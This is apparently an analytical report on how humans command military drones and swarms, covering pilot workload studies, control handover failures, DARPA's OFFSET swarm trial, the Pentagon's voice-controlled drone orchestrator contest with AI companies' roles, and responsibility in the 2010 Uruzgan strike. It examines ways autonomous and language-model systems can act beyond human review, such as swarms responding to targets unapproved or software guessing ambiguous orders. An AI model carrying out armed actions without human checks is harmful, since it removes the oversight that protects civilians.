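| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.83 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.68 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 1.00 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.96 s |

The median response time rose between two drones and three, so Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots could keep track of far fewer drones than the five to seven the researchers had expected. The data hardly support this conclusion, because none of the differences was statistically significant and pilots were almost as fast with four drones as with two. The researchers attribute a few very slow responses with two drones to inadequate training. Practice may have hidden some of the effect of adding drones, since their number rose during the session. The table also lists 59 responses, although eight requests to each of five pilots would give 40.

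The mistakes are more informative than the times. When pilots knew where a drone was, their eyes went almost straight to it, but when they were less sure, they often looked first at another drone, usually one they had just used. A delay of a third of a second rarely matters, but a pilot who confuses two drones could send the wrong one towards a missile launcher.

Official plans involve fewer drones per pilot than the eight in the German example. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a figure of 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft for budget planning, two for each of 500 fighters. This ratio was not a measured fan-out. It is at the bottom of the range of two to four combat drones that worked best in the simulation reviewed by Cummings and colleagues, where operators did not also have to fly an aircraft. Two drones per pilot therefore seems plausible if the software needs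 little attention, but eight would require much better evidence than the Munich experiment or an untested display can provide.

Spoken commands might help because they leave the pilot's hands and eyes free. Shillig and colleagues think that separating the command from the map might reduce interference between the two, but that pilots might remember a drone's position less well if they had not touched it on the screen. They suggest testing both spoken commands and having each drone announce its arrival aloud.

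### Handing a drone to the cockpit

NATO's standard defines handover as the transfer of an aircraft from one controlling authority to another. Its messages include a request for control of a data link and a report on the status of a handover. For example, if a ground operator is giving an Apache gunner Level 4 control of a Gray Eagle, they first have to agree on the drone and the functions to transfer. The helicopter then connects to the drone, the drone starts accepting the gunner's commands, and the gunner confirms that it responds. The ground operator should remain responsible for the flight until that confirmation.

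If any of these steps fails, the two people can end up with different beliefs.

| What happens | Ground operator believes | Gunner believes | Who is really in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator lets go, but the gunner is too busy to take over | The gunner has it | The operator still has it | Nobody |
| The gunner takes over, but the confirmation is lost | The operator still has it | The gunner has it | The gunner |
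| The gunner takes only the camera but thinks the transfer included the flight | The operator has the flight | The gunner has both | Each controls one part |

The first case is plausible. Durbin and Hicks saw gunners ask for Level 4 control and then not take it because they were busy with other tasks. They report no resulting accident, but if an operator had treated the request as the handover, nobody would have been directing the drone. In the second case, both people may send commands and be puzzled when the drone follows only one set. The third case can be dangerous even when the link works perfectly, because the gunner may expect the drone to turn away from a threat that the ground operator has not seen.

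Sending more confirmations does not fully solve the problem. If the gunner confirms the takeover and the operator acknowledges the confirmation, the operator cannot know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and a further reply from the gunner leaves the gunner with the same doubt. In a better design, the drone accepts flight commands from one station at a time and keeps reporting which station that is, and both displays show the latest report. If the reports stop, the displays should show that control is unknown, because the last report may be out of date. The crew of the Predator that crashed in 2016 had no such indication that their station was still in control.

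When a drone's laser is guiding an Apache's missile, the laser has to stay on the target until impact. A change of control while the missile is in flight could move the laser spot or switch it off, so the crew and the ground operator should agree before launch on who will control the camera.

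## One commander over a hundred robots

One person cannot direct a hundred robots separately, as a fighter pilot can with two drones, so researchers have tried commanding them as a swarm, a group of vehicles that coordinate with one another and take orders together. One of the largest tests with real machines was DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which ended with a field exercise at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, in November 2021.

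DARPA wanted up to 250 air and ground robots to support a small infantry unit across about eight city blocks for four to six hours, according to its programme manager's briefing, *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (Chung, 2021). Two teams built rival swarms, one led by Raytheon BBN with Oregon State University and the software company SIFT, and the other led by Northrop Grumman. The Raytheon team measured its commanders' workload. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

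The robots had to search a mock town of 43 buildings for an enemy leader or other valuable target, then secure it. Raytheon's team had hoped to bring 250 robots but managed 183, made up of 139 small multi-rotor drones and 44 wheeled ground robots. None cost more than about $3,900.

### The map table

The commander worked in an upstairs room, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, like the sand tables on which officers plan battles. The commander could use the left hand controller to turn, move or enlarge the model, and the right one to point at a building, a robot or a group of robots and open a menu.

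Pointing at a robot brought up its type, battery level, equipment and current task. When a robot found a bomb or an enemy fighter, an icon appeared on the map with a ring showing the range at which the threat could disable a robot.

The commander had no live video. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reports that the robots analysed their pictures on board and sent back only a notification, such as "door" or "hazard". The team had tried video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor and the network could not carry many of them. The commander therefore could not check what the software had recognised against the original picture.

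Orders to the swarm were called tactics. Chung lists about 40 for the Raytheon system, including surveying or surrounding a building, landing and stopping. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, a 2023 paper by the interface's designers (Walker, Hamell and colleagues), describes a tactic as a narrower version of a play. The commander could assign a tactic to particular robots or a labelled group, or let software choose the robots.

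The team also wrote a mission plan in advance, combining many tactics into stages. The plan appeared above the map as a tree with red buttons, and pressing one button could send out dozens of robots. The commander decided when to start each stage but could hardly change the plan once the mission had begun.

### One order from start to finish

To inspect the outside of a building, the commander points the right-hand controller at it, opens the menu and selects "Surveil". The order goes to the dispatcher, a central program that turns tactics into instructions for individual robots. "Surveil" needs five drones, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The dispatcher picks the nearest free drones with the right cameras and contacts them over a mobile-phone network the team set up for the exercise.

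According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023), each drone then climbs to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres and plans its own route. The planning method is partly random, so drones that start close together tend to find different routes. A drone that finds no clear route hovers and keeps trying until it finds one or its battery runs low.

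At the building, the drones with forward-facing cameras descend, often to about five metres, and look for signs that DARPA has posted. Each discovery appears as an icon on the commander's map. The drones then fly back to where they took off. If one runs low on battery before finishing, it flies back early and the dispatcher can send another to complete the search.

In this example, a person chose the building and the moment. Software chose the five drones, and each drone chose its own route. The commander could look at the planned routes but did not have to approve them. If a drone stayed stuck, the commander could "nudge" it a little higher so it could try again, or stop it and give it another task.

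The radio mast needed a clear line of sight, so robots often lost contact behind buildings and always did inside them. A robot out of contact still had its task and its route planner, but it could not receive new orders, including an order to stop. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), who built Northrop Grumman's swarm, point out in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that Raytheon's robots shared their positions through the mast, so two nearby robots without a connection were more likely to collide. Northrop Grumman's robots could pass messages directly to one another.

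### Half an hour of overload in seventeen hours

Two commanders took turns, and the researchers collected usable data from 12 shifts. Four of these took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots because of rain. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated five components of workload and combined them into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

| Component | What the researchers measured | What was missing |
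|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Heart rate and its variability, background noise | Much of the noise data |
| Physical | Heart rate, breathing rate, posture | Nothing major |
| Speech | Rate, pitch, intensity and presence of speech | Most or all data from six shifts |
| Auditory | Background noise | The meter failed at some point in every shift |
| Visual | Nothing, because an eye tracker would not fit under the headset | All of it |

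The commanders' workload rose above the overload threshold in eight of the 12 shifts, but usually for a short time. Of 12,181 workload estimates, 377 showed overload, representing about 31 minutes out of almost 17 hours. That is about 3.1 per cent of the estimates, although the abstract gives 3.2 per cent. According to the abstract, the commanders crossed the threshold "frequently", which refers to how often overload occurred rather than how long it lasted.

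On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a shift, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. During that period, 16.2 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 4.7 per cent afterwards. The commander would normally have waited for robots to clear their own traffic jams, but during the visit began sending orders early to get them moving.

A swarm sometimes does better if its operator leaves it alone for a while after an order, because a new order can disrupt the robots before they have settled into the last one. Walker and colleagues call this "neglect benevolence". The fan-out formula instead assumes that a vehicle's performance gets worse the longer its operator ignores it. The OFFSET commanders had to deal with both situations, since large searches often recovered without intervention but a single stuck robot might not.

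The longest overload, four and a quarter minutes, came the next day. The phone network had failed repeatedly, the team had restarted the system with only 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was struggling to get any orders through. Faults could therefore cause more work than a large swarm that was behaving normally. They also left the commanders waiting for long periods with nothing flying, which lowered the overall percentage of time they were overloaded.

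The workload scores are rough. For the visual component, the researchers substituted an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Because an average has no peaks, the study could have missed moments when the commander had too much to look at. One of the two commanders considered vision the largest part of the workload. Stress inflated the scores by raising the commanders' heart and breathing rates. At the start of the visitors' shift, the algorithm's physical workload score was 61 for someone who was hardly exerting themselves. The commanders rated their overall workload at 33 out of 100 on average, while the algorithm's estimate was 47.

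Commanders said afterwards that starting a stage of the mission plan took little effort but made them anxious, because one wrong press could have serious consequences. Choosing robots one by one was much harder. One commander felt "red lined" when the system's automatic choice could not be trusted. That commander's shift mixed real and simulated drones, and only the simulated ones could be picked, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the people outside.

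### How many robots, and how many people

On the visitors' day, the team set out 91 real robots, and 74 of them moved in the first 35 minutes. Over the whole shift, the commander used 103 different vehicles, including simulated ones. They were not all active at once, because a drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and simulated enemies disabled many robots soon after they set off.

Popular Science gives the swarm's size as 130 real robots and 30 simulated ones. Of the shifts that Adams and colleagues list, only one, on 18 November, had 130 or more real robots ready. Two commanders shared that shift, each taking half of the team's area, and together they used 110 different vehicles. One thought that sharing reduced the workload, but the other thought it added work because each had to keep track of what the other was doing.

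The two commanders had helped develop the system, worked on the project for four years and used the interface for several hours a week, so Airforce Technology's report that operators succeeded "with very little training" does not describe them. The study cannot show how an infantry soldier would do after a short course.

The commanders also had help with decisions. Another team member told them which parts of the plan to start and which tactics to order, so the "commander" was partly an operator carrying out somebody else's instructions. Other people ran the dispatcher, changed batteries and watched for unsafe drones. One person walked among the parked drones with a radio beacon to "revive" those that simulated enemies had disabled. Adams and colleagues do not give the total number of people.

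Taranta and colleagues report that one operator on the Northrop Grumman team controlled 174 robots, while a separate commander decided what the swarm should do. The team also had an engineer to monitor the robots' condition, a field operations officer, a network engineer and eight or nine support staff. That makes 13 or 14 people, or about 13 robots per person. This is still far fewer people per robot than in Ukraine, where one small attack drone can need a crew of up to six, although the OFFSET robots were unarmed and worked on a training range.

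Those 174 robots mostly searched. The ground robots could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings by themselves, so the Northrop Grumman team mainly took part in the reconnaissance phase. In that phase, the operator could put the available robots to work using only nine tactics.

Space also limited the size of the swarm. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the robots had to be parked well apart. Brown and Adams calculated that the launch area they expected to use had room for 192 drones and 14 ground robots, fewer than the 240 the team was then planning to deploy.

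The robots could also recognise people and objects more easily than they would in real combat, because DARPA had marked doors, bombs, civilians and enemy fighters with printed square codes. The robots looked up each code in a table. Some signs had a large outer code that showed only whether they stood for a person or an object, and a smaller one inside that showed whether it was hostile. A robot had to get close to tell a civilian from an enemy, but once it had read the inner code, there was little doubt. Adams and colleagues accept that more recognition errors could mean more work for the commander.

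Radio failures could also cut the commander off from the whole swarm. On 17 November, the team launched drones in strong gusts while the map was receiving no position data. Some of the older drones began to fall, but the commander could not start calling them back until the data returned, about six minutes after launch. On another occasion, the other commander sent out robots while positions on the map were at least half a minute out of date, and described this as "flying blind".

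### Small swarms since OFFSET

The armed swarms that followed have been much smaller. In Ukraine, the Lviv company Sine Engineering supplies Pasika, whose drones communicate with one another by radio while they wait for a strike order. According to an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, an operator in Ukraine's National Guard found Pasika highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for drones attacking one at a time. Another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when a single operator controlled one scout drone and two bombers. The company says it has since tested groups of up to 25 drones.

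In January 2026, the Pentagon released video of a live-fire test in which one soldier directed three small attack drones against separate targets. The drones used Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion. According to Chip.pl, this was probably the first documented lethal attack by several drones under one person's control, but that is doubtful if the report about Swarmer is correct.

The British Army has completed eight weeks of trials with eight drones, according to Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory. Two groups of companies supplied competing systems, and the army plans more trials into 2027.

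| Swarm | What the person decides | What the software does | If the operator's link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika | The area, the target and when to strike | Flies the drones to the area and keeps them circling | Not reported |
| Swarmer | The target, found with the scout | Sends the bombers to attack it | Not reported |
| US test | The targets | Coordinates the attacks by priority and replaces lost drones | Each drone continues its task |
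| British trials | Not reported | Coordinates the drones on tasks such as reconnaissance | Not reported |

The missing answers matter most for the armed systems. A Pasika drone that loses its link while circling has presumably received no order to strike, so it should not attack. But the operator of a Swarmer bomber already on its way to a target may have no way to call it back.

The American drones carry on, as a single drone with terminal guidance does, but the soldier may now be unable to stop three attacks instead of one. If the enemy shoots one drone down, another can take over its target without a new decision by the soldier, so selecting a target commits the whole group to it.

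Drones can coordinate without a radio link, but then one drone's mistake can spread to others. The Straits Times describes Russia's V2U attack drones, which recognise one another by the colour of their wings. Drones with the first colour attack the most important target, and those with the next colour attack the second most important. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones behind may follow it. Some Ukrainian analysts think dependable swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because it is hard to build radio networks that let so many drones share data.

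### What one person can check

Whether one person controls a swarm depends on which decision is meant. The OFFSET commanders dealt with some decisions one at a time, others in batches, and some not at all.

| Decision | How the OFFSET commander handled it |
|---|---|
| Which building to search | One at a time, or many at once by starting a stage of the plan |
| Which robots to send | Usually left to the dispatcher |
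| Which route each robot takes | Left to the robot, but visible on the map |
| What a coded sign means | Left to the robot; the commander saw an icon |
| What to do about a stuck robot | One at a time, if the robot could not free itself |
| Whether to disable an enemy | Could send robots to do it, but robots could also respond on their own |

The last row is the most important for armed swarms. The robots carried radio beacons in place of weapons. When a robot recognised a printed sign, the software looked up what the sign stood for and triggered any required response. Adams and colleagues describe no step in which the commander approved each response. That was harmless with printed signs, but with real weapons, a single order to search an area could, under the same design, lead to several attacks that nobody had reviewed.

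A low workload does not show that the commander would have noticed. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, warn that giving a swarm more autonomy can reduce both the operator's workload and their awareness of what is happening. The Fort Campbell study measured workload, stress and fatigue, but not how well the commanders understood what their robots were doing.

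A soldier with three drones has time to check and approve each drone's target. If a commander with a hundred armed drones needed ten seconds to judge each target, checking them all would take almost 17 minutes. That is longer than many of the OFFSET drones could stay in the air, and the first targets might have moved by the time the commander reached the last. The commander could instead approve a rule for the whole group, such as "attack any armoured vehicle north of the river before noon". The commander can then judge whether the rule is sound, but the software determines whether a particular vehicle fits it.

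## Commanding mixed drone fleets by voice and text

The OFFSET commanders gave most of their orders by pointing at a map and choosing from a menu. On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition, with up to $100 million in awards, for software that would instead take orders in ordinary language for a mixed fleet of aircraft, ground robots and boats. The Pentagon calls this software an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) lists the organisers as the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Navy and the unit itself, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

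The organisers no longer wanted almost every drone to need its own trained operator. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes the goal as one ordinary service member, without special training, directing a whole group by speech or text. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. His list resembles Miller's kinds of instruction for delegating to software, but unlike someone calling a play, Donovan's operator would not have to know which plays exist, only what to achieve.

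Companies had twelve days to apply, and those selected had to be ready for testing within ten days of being told. The organisers planned five increasingly difficult phases over about six months. A company that failed a phase was eliminated, and none could join after the first phase had begun. The early work involved only software, and real vehicles were to be added later. Later phases covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which could refer to the end of a flight or the destruction of a target.

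By late November, the competition's organisers had not published any results. The Pentagon announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced and promised to publish results when the competition ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov adds that evaluators had tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload, so the organisers may have measurements that are not yet public.

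### One order in six steps

In one sample order from the guidance to companies, the vehicles must "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" unless a threat crosses a line on the map called Line Bravo. Suppose a soldier speaks this order to two quadcopters and a ground robot watching a river crossing.

Software first turns speech into text. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then turns the text into a structured task with fields such as which vehicles, what action, where and until when. A planner works out what each vehicle should do. The system reads back its interpretation of the order, the soldier approves or corrects it, and the vehicles carry it out. Real products may merge or skip some of these steps.

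| Step | What should happen | What could go wrong with this order |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | Software writes down the soldier's words | Gunfire drowns out everything after "tasking", so the exception disappears |
| Text to structured task | The language model fills in the form | It takes "threat" to mean any vehicle, when the soldier meant an armed one |
| Task to vehicle plans | The planner gives each vehicle actions it can perform | Both quadcopters land to save power and can no longer see the line |
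| Read-back | The system states how it understood the order | It repeats the soldier's own words, which hide the mistakes |
| Approval | The soldier accepts or corrects the plan | The soldier is busy and accepts without checking |
| Execution | The vehicles follow the plan and report | A farmer's truck crosses the line while the link is down, and the vehicles treat it as a threat |

The order is also incomplete, even if the software recognizes every word. It tells the vehicles to wait unless a threat crosses the line, but not whether they should then report it, follow it, withdraw or attack. A human section leader would know from the briefing which of these the soldier meant, or would ask. Software can ask too, but Breaking Defense describes adapting a plan without stopping to ask for new instructions as one of the main technical challenges, partly because jamming may make it impossible to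 reach a human. Designers therefore have a reason to let the software guess what the soldier meant.

Mixed fleets are harder to command because the same order can affect different vehicles differently. If the order is to hold position and save battery, a ground robot can do both by standing still. A quadcopter uses power while it hovers, so the two goals conflict and the planner has to prioritize one. Even simple commands can be ambiguous. The competition's software is supposed to handle the word "left", which could mean the soldier's left, the vehicle's left or the left of the map.

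Small error rates also add up. Suppose that speech recognition, interpretation and planning each handle 97 orders in 100 correctly, and that their errors are independent. About 91 orders in 100 then get through all three steps without a mistake. If the soldier catches four out of five mistakes at read-back, about two faulty orders in every 100 still reach the vehicles, and if the soldier catches only half, more than four do. The soldier would probably catch a smaller share as the software improved, because of automation bias.

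Speech recognition is a weak point in this chain, as it was in the IMPACT experiment. It has improved since then, but longer orders are more likely to contain an error. If a program gets one word in 20 wrong at random, more than half of all 15-word orders will contain at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes are harmless, and a language model can often work out the intended word from the rest of the sentence. But the model may also complete a partly recognized order with plausible words that the soldier didn't say.

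### What a useful read-back costs

Soldiers already repeat orders over the radio to show that they have heard them, but repeating the words does little to show that they have understood. For the river crossing, a useful read-back from the software might be: "Both drones will land on the near bank and the robot will keep its camera on the line. If any armed vehicle crosses, the robot reports it and drone one takes off to follow. No weapons." This shows the soldier how the software interpreted "threat" and how it filled the gap.

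At a normal speaking pace, the order takes about six seconds and this read-back about 14. During the read-back, the soldier also has to listen for the radio and everything else. A read-back on a screen is quicker, especially if a map shows where each vehicle will go, but the soldier then has to look down, which voice control was supposed to avoid. One compromise is a short acknowledgement for simple, reversible orders and a full read-back for orders that contain a condition or involve weapons.

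The timing of approval is also a problem. A soldier who accepts this plan at noon has accepted what the vehicles will do if a truck crosses the line at three o'clock, when the soldier may be asleep or out of contact. The soldier has left the judgement about that truck to the software, as a commander does when approving a rule for a whole swarm.

Voice control can also let someone without authority move the vehicles, perhaps without knowing it. A stick or touchscreen responds to whoever is sitting at it, but a headset may pick up a shout from another crew member or a voice on the radio, which the system could treat as an order. To prevent this, the system has to recognise the speaker or require a deliberate act, such as holding down a button, before it accepts a spoken order.

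The organisers recognised part of the problem. Donovan wanted the human to keep a clear understanding of what the system was doing and why. The guidance also required displays to show realistically whether communications were available and how the vehicles were behaving, to prevent "false assumptions of control". The crew of the Predator that crashed in 2016 had more control than they thought. Soldiers commanding a fleet by voice are more likely to make the opposite mistake. They might say "stop", hear the software in the vehicle acknowledge the command and not realise that the drones never received it.

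### Where the suppliers drew the line

Several AI companies had to decide how much of this process they were willing to take on. OpenAI's technology was supposed to only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, according to two people quoted in *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report in the *Los Angeles Times*. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting.

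Two of OpenAI's partners included its open-source model in their bids, but OpenAI did not enter the competition itself, and a spokesperson called its involvement cursory. The defence contractor Applied Intuition led one of those bids. A diagram in it showed OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines, and another company, Noda AI, was to supply the software that controlled the drones. OpenAI said it would ensure that any use followed its policies. That may be hard to enforce, because a partner can run an open-source model on its own computers and change what the model is connected to.

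Some defence officials wanted the same limit, telling Bloomberg that generative AI (software that produces text or other content) should only translate and not control how drones behave. Several people familiar with the competition also worried about software turning speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop.

Translation is a narrower job than control, but the order at the river shows that it still involves decisions. A program that turns "threat" into "any vehicle" helps determine what the drones will react to, even if a different program flies them and a third releases the weapon. Limiting a model to translation works best if it can only fill in a form, if a blank field triggers a question, and if a person sees the completed form before anything moves. Without those conditions, a company could formally exclude its model from targeting while the model's wording still influenced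 what was targeted.

Anthropic, another AI company, proposed a larger role for its Claude model. The model would translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, but would not be used for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to support fully autonomous weapons. A person familiar with the bid said that Anthropic did not think it conflicted with this refusal, because a human could still monitor the system and stop it if necessary. The human would need a working link to do so, and the competition's guidance said that companies should expect intermittent links. The organisers did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not find out why.

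Google withdrew after the organisers had selected its proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, from records it had seen, that the company gave notice on 11 February, following an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". In the longer text carried by UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about the review. Some employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed.

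The review's findings are not public, so it is uncertain whether Google withdrew because of ethics, staffing or both. Google still works with the military. In April it amended its Pentagon contract to give the military access to its models for any lawful government purpose, although more than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing classified military work, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. The company distinguished between giving access to existing models and developing special ones for the Pentagon. This distinction is about who builds the final system, whereas OpenAI's was about which task the model performs. Elon Musk's xAI, bidding with SpaceX, and the data company Palantir stayed in the competition.

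### Fury and the Boxer

Companies have shown that vehicles can act on orders in plain language. Scout AI, an American company, demonstrated a system called Fury that directed a ground robot and several drones from a written objective. Flaherty's *Swarm control* reports that Fury ran on real vehicles without scripted control or manual intervention. Fury uses a vision-language-action model, which turns video and a text instruction directly into commands for the robot.

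Such a model can respond to things that no designer listed in advance, whereas a language model that fills in forms can only give orders that the forms allow. But a model that goes straight from words and pictures to movement may leave no completed form for a person to check. Fury seems to address this problem at least partly, since a frame from the company's video shows the system's interpretations beside the picture of the vehicles.

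NextGen Defense describes a search-and-destroy mission from Scout AI's footage. The system confirmed the order and sent ground robots to hidden positions. Drones took off from them, searched for the target and shared their sensor data. Once they had located it, one drone attacked while another watched and produced a report. The description includes no separate approval between finding the target and striking it, though the video may have left one out. The initial order can therefore matter more than it would with human pilots, who could each question it on the way.

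For the second demonstration, the Australian start-up Breaker and the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall fitted voice control to a Boxer, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle. After less than 30 minutes of training, one soldier directed a group of drones through the vehicle's standard headset while performing a crew commander's normal duties, according to Defense News' *New human-machine interface will help Boxer punch above its weight* (2026). Breaker's co-founder, Michael Irwin, calls the software a "digital crew member" that would remove the need to carry extra drone operators in the back.

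The companies put the software into a simulator within weeks and into a real Boxer in under six months. Spider's Web's *Mówi do czołgu, a w niebo leci rój. Tak wygląda nowa wojna* cautions that the demonstration was mainly about how the crew gave commands, not a finished system for launching dozens of armed robots. Further trials are due in mid-2027. Irwin thinks a crew could one day command the Boxer itself the same way, for example by telling the turret to watch a particular direction, but he expects cultural resistance.

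### What the demonstrations did not measure

Neither demonstration came with an error rate, a workload score or a comparison with another control mode, and the accounts of the Boxer do not give the number of drones or orders. Even if the soldier had given 20 orders and the software had understood them all, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. To be reasonably sure that it was below 1 per cent, the companies would need about 300 consecutive orders without a mistake, given amid the noise and stress in which soldiers would use the system.

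A better trial would have the same crews command the same vehicles by voice, by text and by a map with plays. It would include orders with missing or contradictory parts, and count how often the software prompted the crew for clarification, how often it chose an interpretation without prompting, and how often the crew noticed when that interpretation was wrong. It would also time each order until the correct vehicle did what the crew intended, because an order that takes six seconds to speak and two attempts to correct may be slower than using a menu.

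The benefits are plausible even without such a trial. People usually talk faster than they type, and speaking leaves a soldier's hands free to hold a weapon under fire. An armoured vehicle also has little room for more operators or screens. Thirty minutes of training may be enough to learn how to speak to the system, particularly for someone who presumably already knew how to command a crew, but it is not enough to learn which orders the software misinterprets.

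Noise interferes with spoken orders but not typed ones. A typed order also leaves a record that the soldier can read before sending, so text suits a headquarters or a parked vehicle better than a firefight. Both speech and text can be ambiguous, but a second way of giving commands can reduce the ambiguity. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for systems that also accept touch, which would let a soldier say "watch this" while pressing a bridge on the map to show which one is meant. Touch also lets the soldier bypass the language model when it has misunderstood. An order to stop should not have to wait for a program to interpret it, so a physical button in the turret that halts every vehicle that can still receive the signal would be worthwhile.

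## Who was held responsible: Uruzgan 2010 and Patriot 2003

It can be hard to say who should answer for a mistake when software helps decide what counts as a threat, and just as hard when people make every decision. People made every decision in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in February 2010, when American forces mistook three vehicles full of civilians for an insurgent convoy and attacked them. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the American air defence system Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles and shot down two of them. Patriot is a missile battery, not an unmanned vehicle, but it is a useful comparison because its crews supervised automated firing.

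### From the video to the strike

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and Afghan troops were waiting to search the village of Khod. Intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them, and a Predator was following vehicles several miles away. The team's commander could not see the vehicles, so he depended on what others told him.

| Part in the strike | Who | What they had to go on |
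|---|---|---|
| Watched | The Predator's crew in Nevada and video analysts in Florida, called screeners | The drone's video |
| Interpreted | The screeners, who typed their judgements to the crew, and the crew, who chose what to pass on by radio | The video, and the crew's expectation of an attack |
| Authorised | The ground commander at Khod | Radio reports relayed by his air controller, and intercepted messages |
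| Fired | Kiowa helicopter crews | The commander's clearance, and an emergency call that overstated the danger |

*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the morning from the investigation's files. At 5.36 a.m. the screeners reported a child beside one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two children. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot told the air controller about "two possible children", which was weaker than what the screeners had typed.

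At about 7.10 the screeners judged that the vehicles were leaving the area and too far from the troops to be outflanking them. The crew never passed this on. The pilot later told investigators that he had made the conservative choice, meaning the one that protected the troops on the ground.

The helicopter crews were also misinformed. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but by the time his request reached the crews, it described troops already fighting the enemy.

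Meanwhile, staff at a headquarters in Kandahar measured the distance between the vehicles and Khod as 12.8 kilometres, more than twice what it had been at the start. A military lawyer advised that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike, and the officers agreed to have other helicopters stop the vehicles and search them. A colonel at a higher headquarters had already telephoned to press for an attack. He thought the vehicles were approaching Khod because he had missed the direction marker on the drone's video.

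The commander at Khod did not know about the plan to stop the vehicles. He expected them to reach him within 15 to 20 minutes, though one of the helicopter pilots thought the drive would take about three hours. He cleared the Kiowas to attack. He told investigators that he had reported this to Kandahar beforehand, but they could not check because their transcripts of his reports ended at 6.50.

The helicopters fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles, but the Predator did not fire. The helicopters stopped when a crew saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children were there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while Holder's *The Compliance Trap and the Protection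 of Civilians* (2021) puts the dead at no fewer than 16. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian from poor villages in neighbouring Daikundi province (Geographical Imaginations, *Under Afghan Skies (1)*).

### The findings and the six letters

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He found that they had ignored or played down information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force. He praised the ground commander for waiting several hours before acting, but thought the crew and the command posts had wasted that time.

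McHale also found that the command posts had failed to analyse the situation for the commander. At Kandahar, the officer in charge overnight had been in the post for three weeks and had little training. His senior officers were asleep, and he saw no need to wake them. Afterwards, two command posts waited 12 hours before reporting likely civilian casualties. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* adds that the special operations headquarters at first refused to report the casualties, although the drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

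General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, sent letters of reprimand to four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and letters of admonishment to two junior officers. These were administrative rather than criminal penalties, though a reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times. McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew separately. In its response, the US Air Force (2010) attributed the failures to both ground and air units, including the special operations forces and the command posts.

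Holder thinks the fault went beyond bad reporting. To justify the strike, the people involved needed to identify weapons, men of fighting age and "tactical manoeuvring". Holder argues that they concentrated on these requirements and never seriously asked whether the passengers were insurgents at all. They could then treat the strike as lawful whatever its outcome, he argues, which would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for more than poor work. He does not accuse them of knowingly attacking civilians.

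The lawyer at Kandahar applied the same rules and advised against a strike, so the rules could have protected the convoy if his advice had reached Khod in time. But he also told investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times". If one lawyer could hold both views, a worried commander had wide discretion under that definition to order a strike.

### One minute to identify a Tornado

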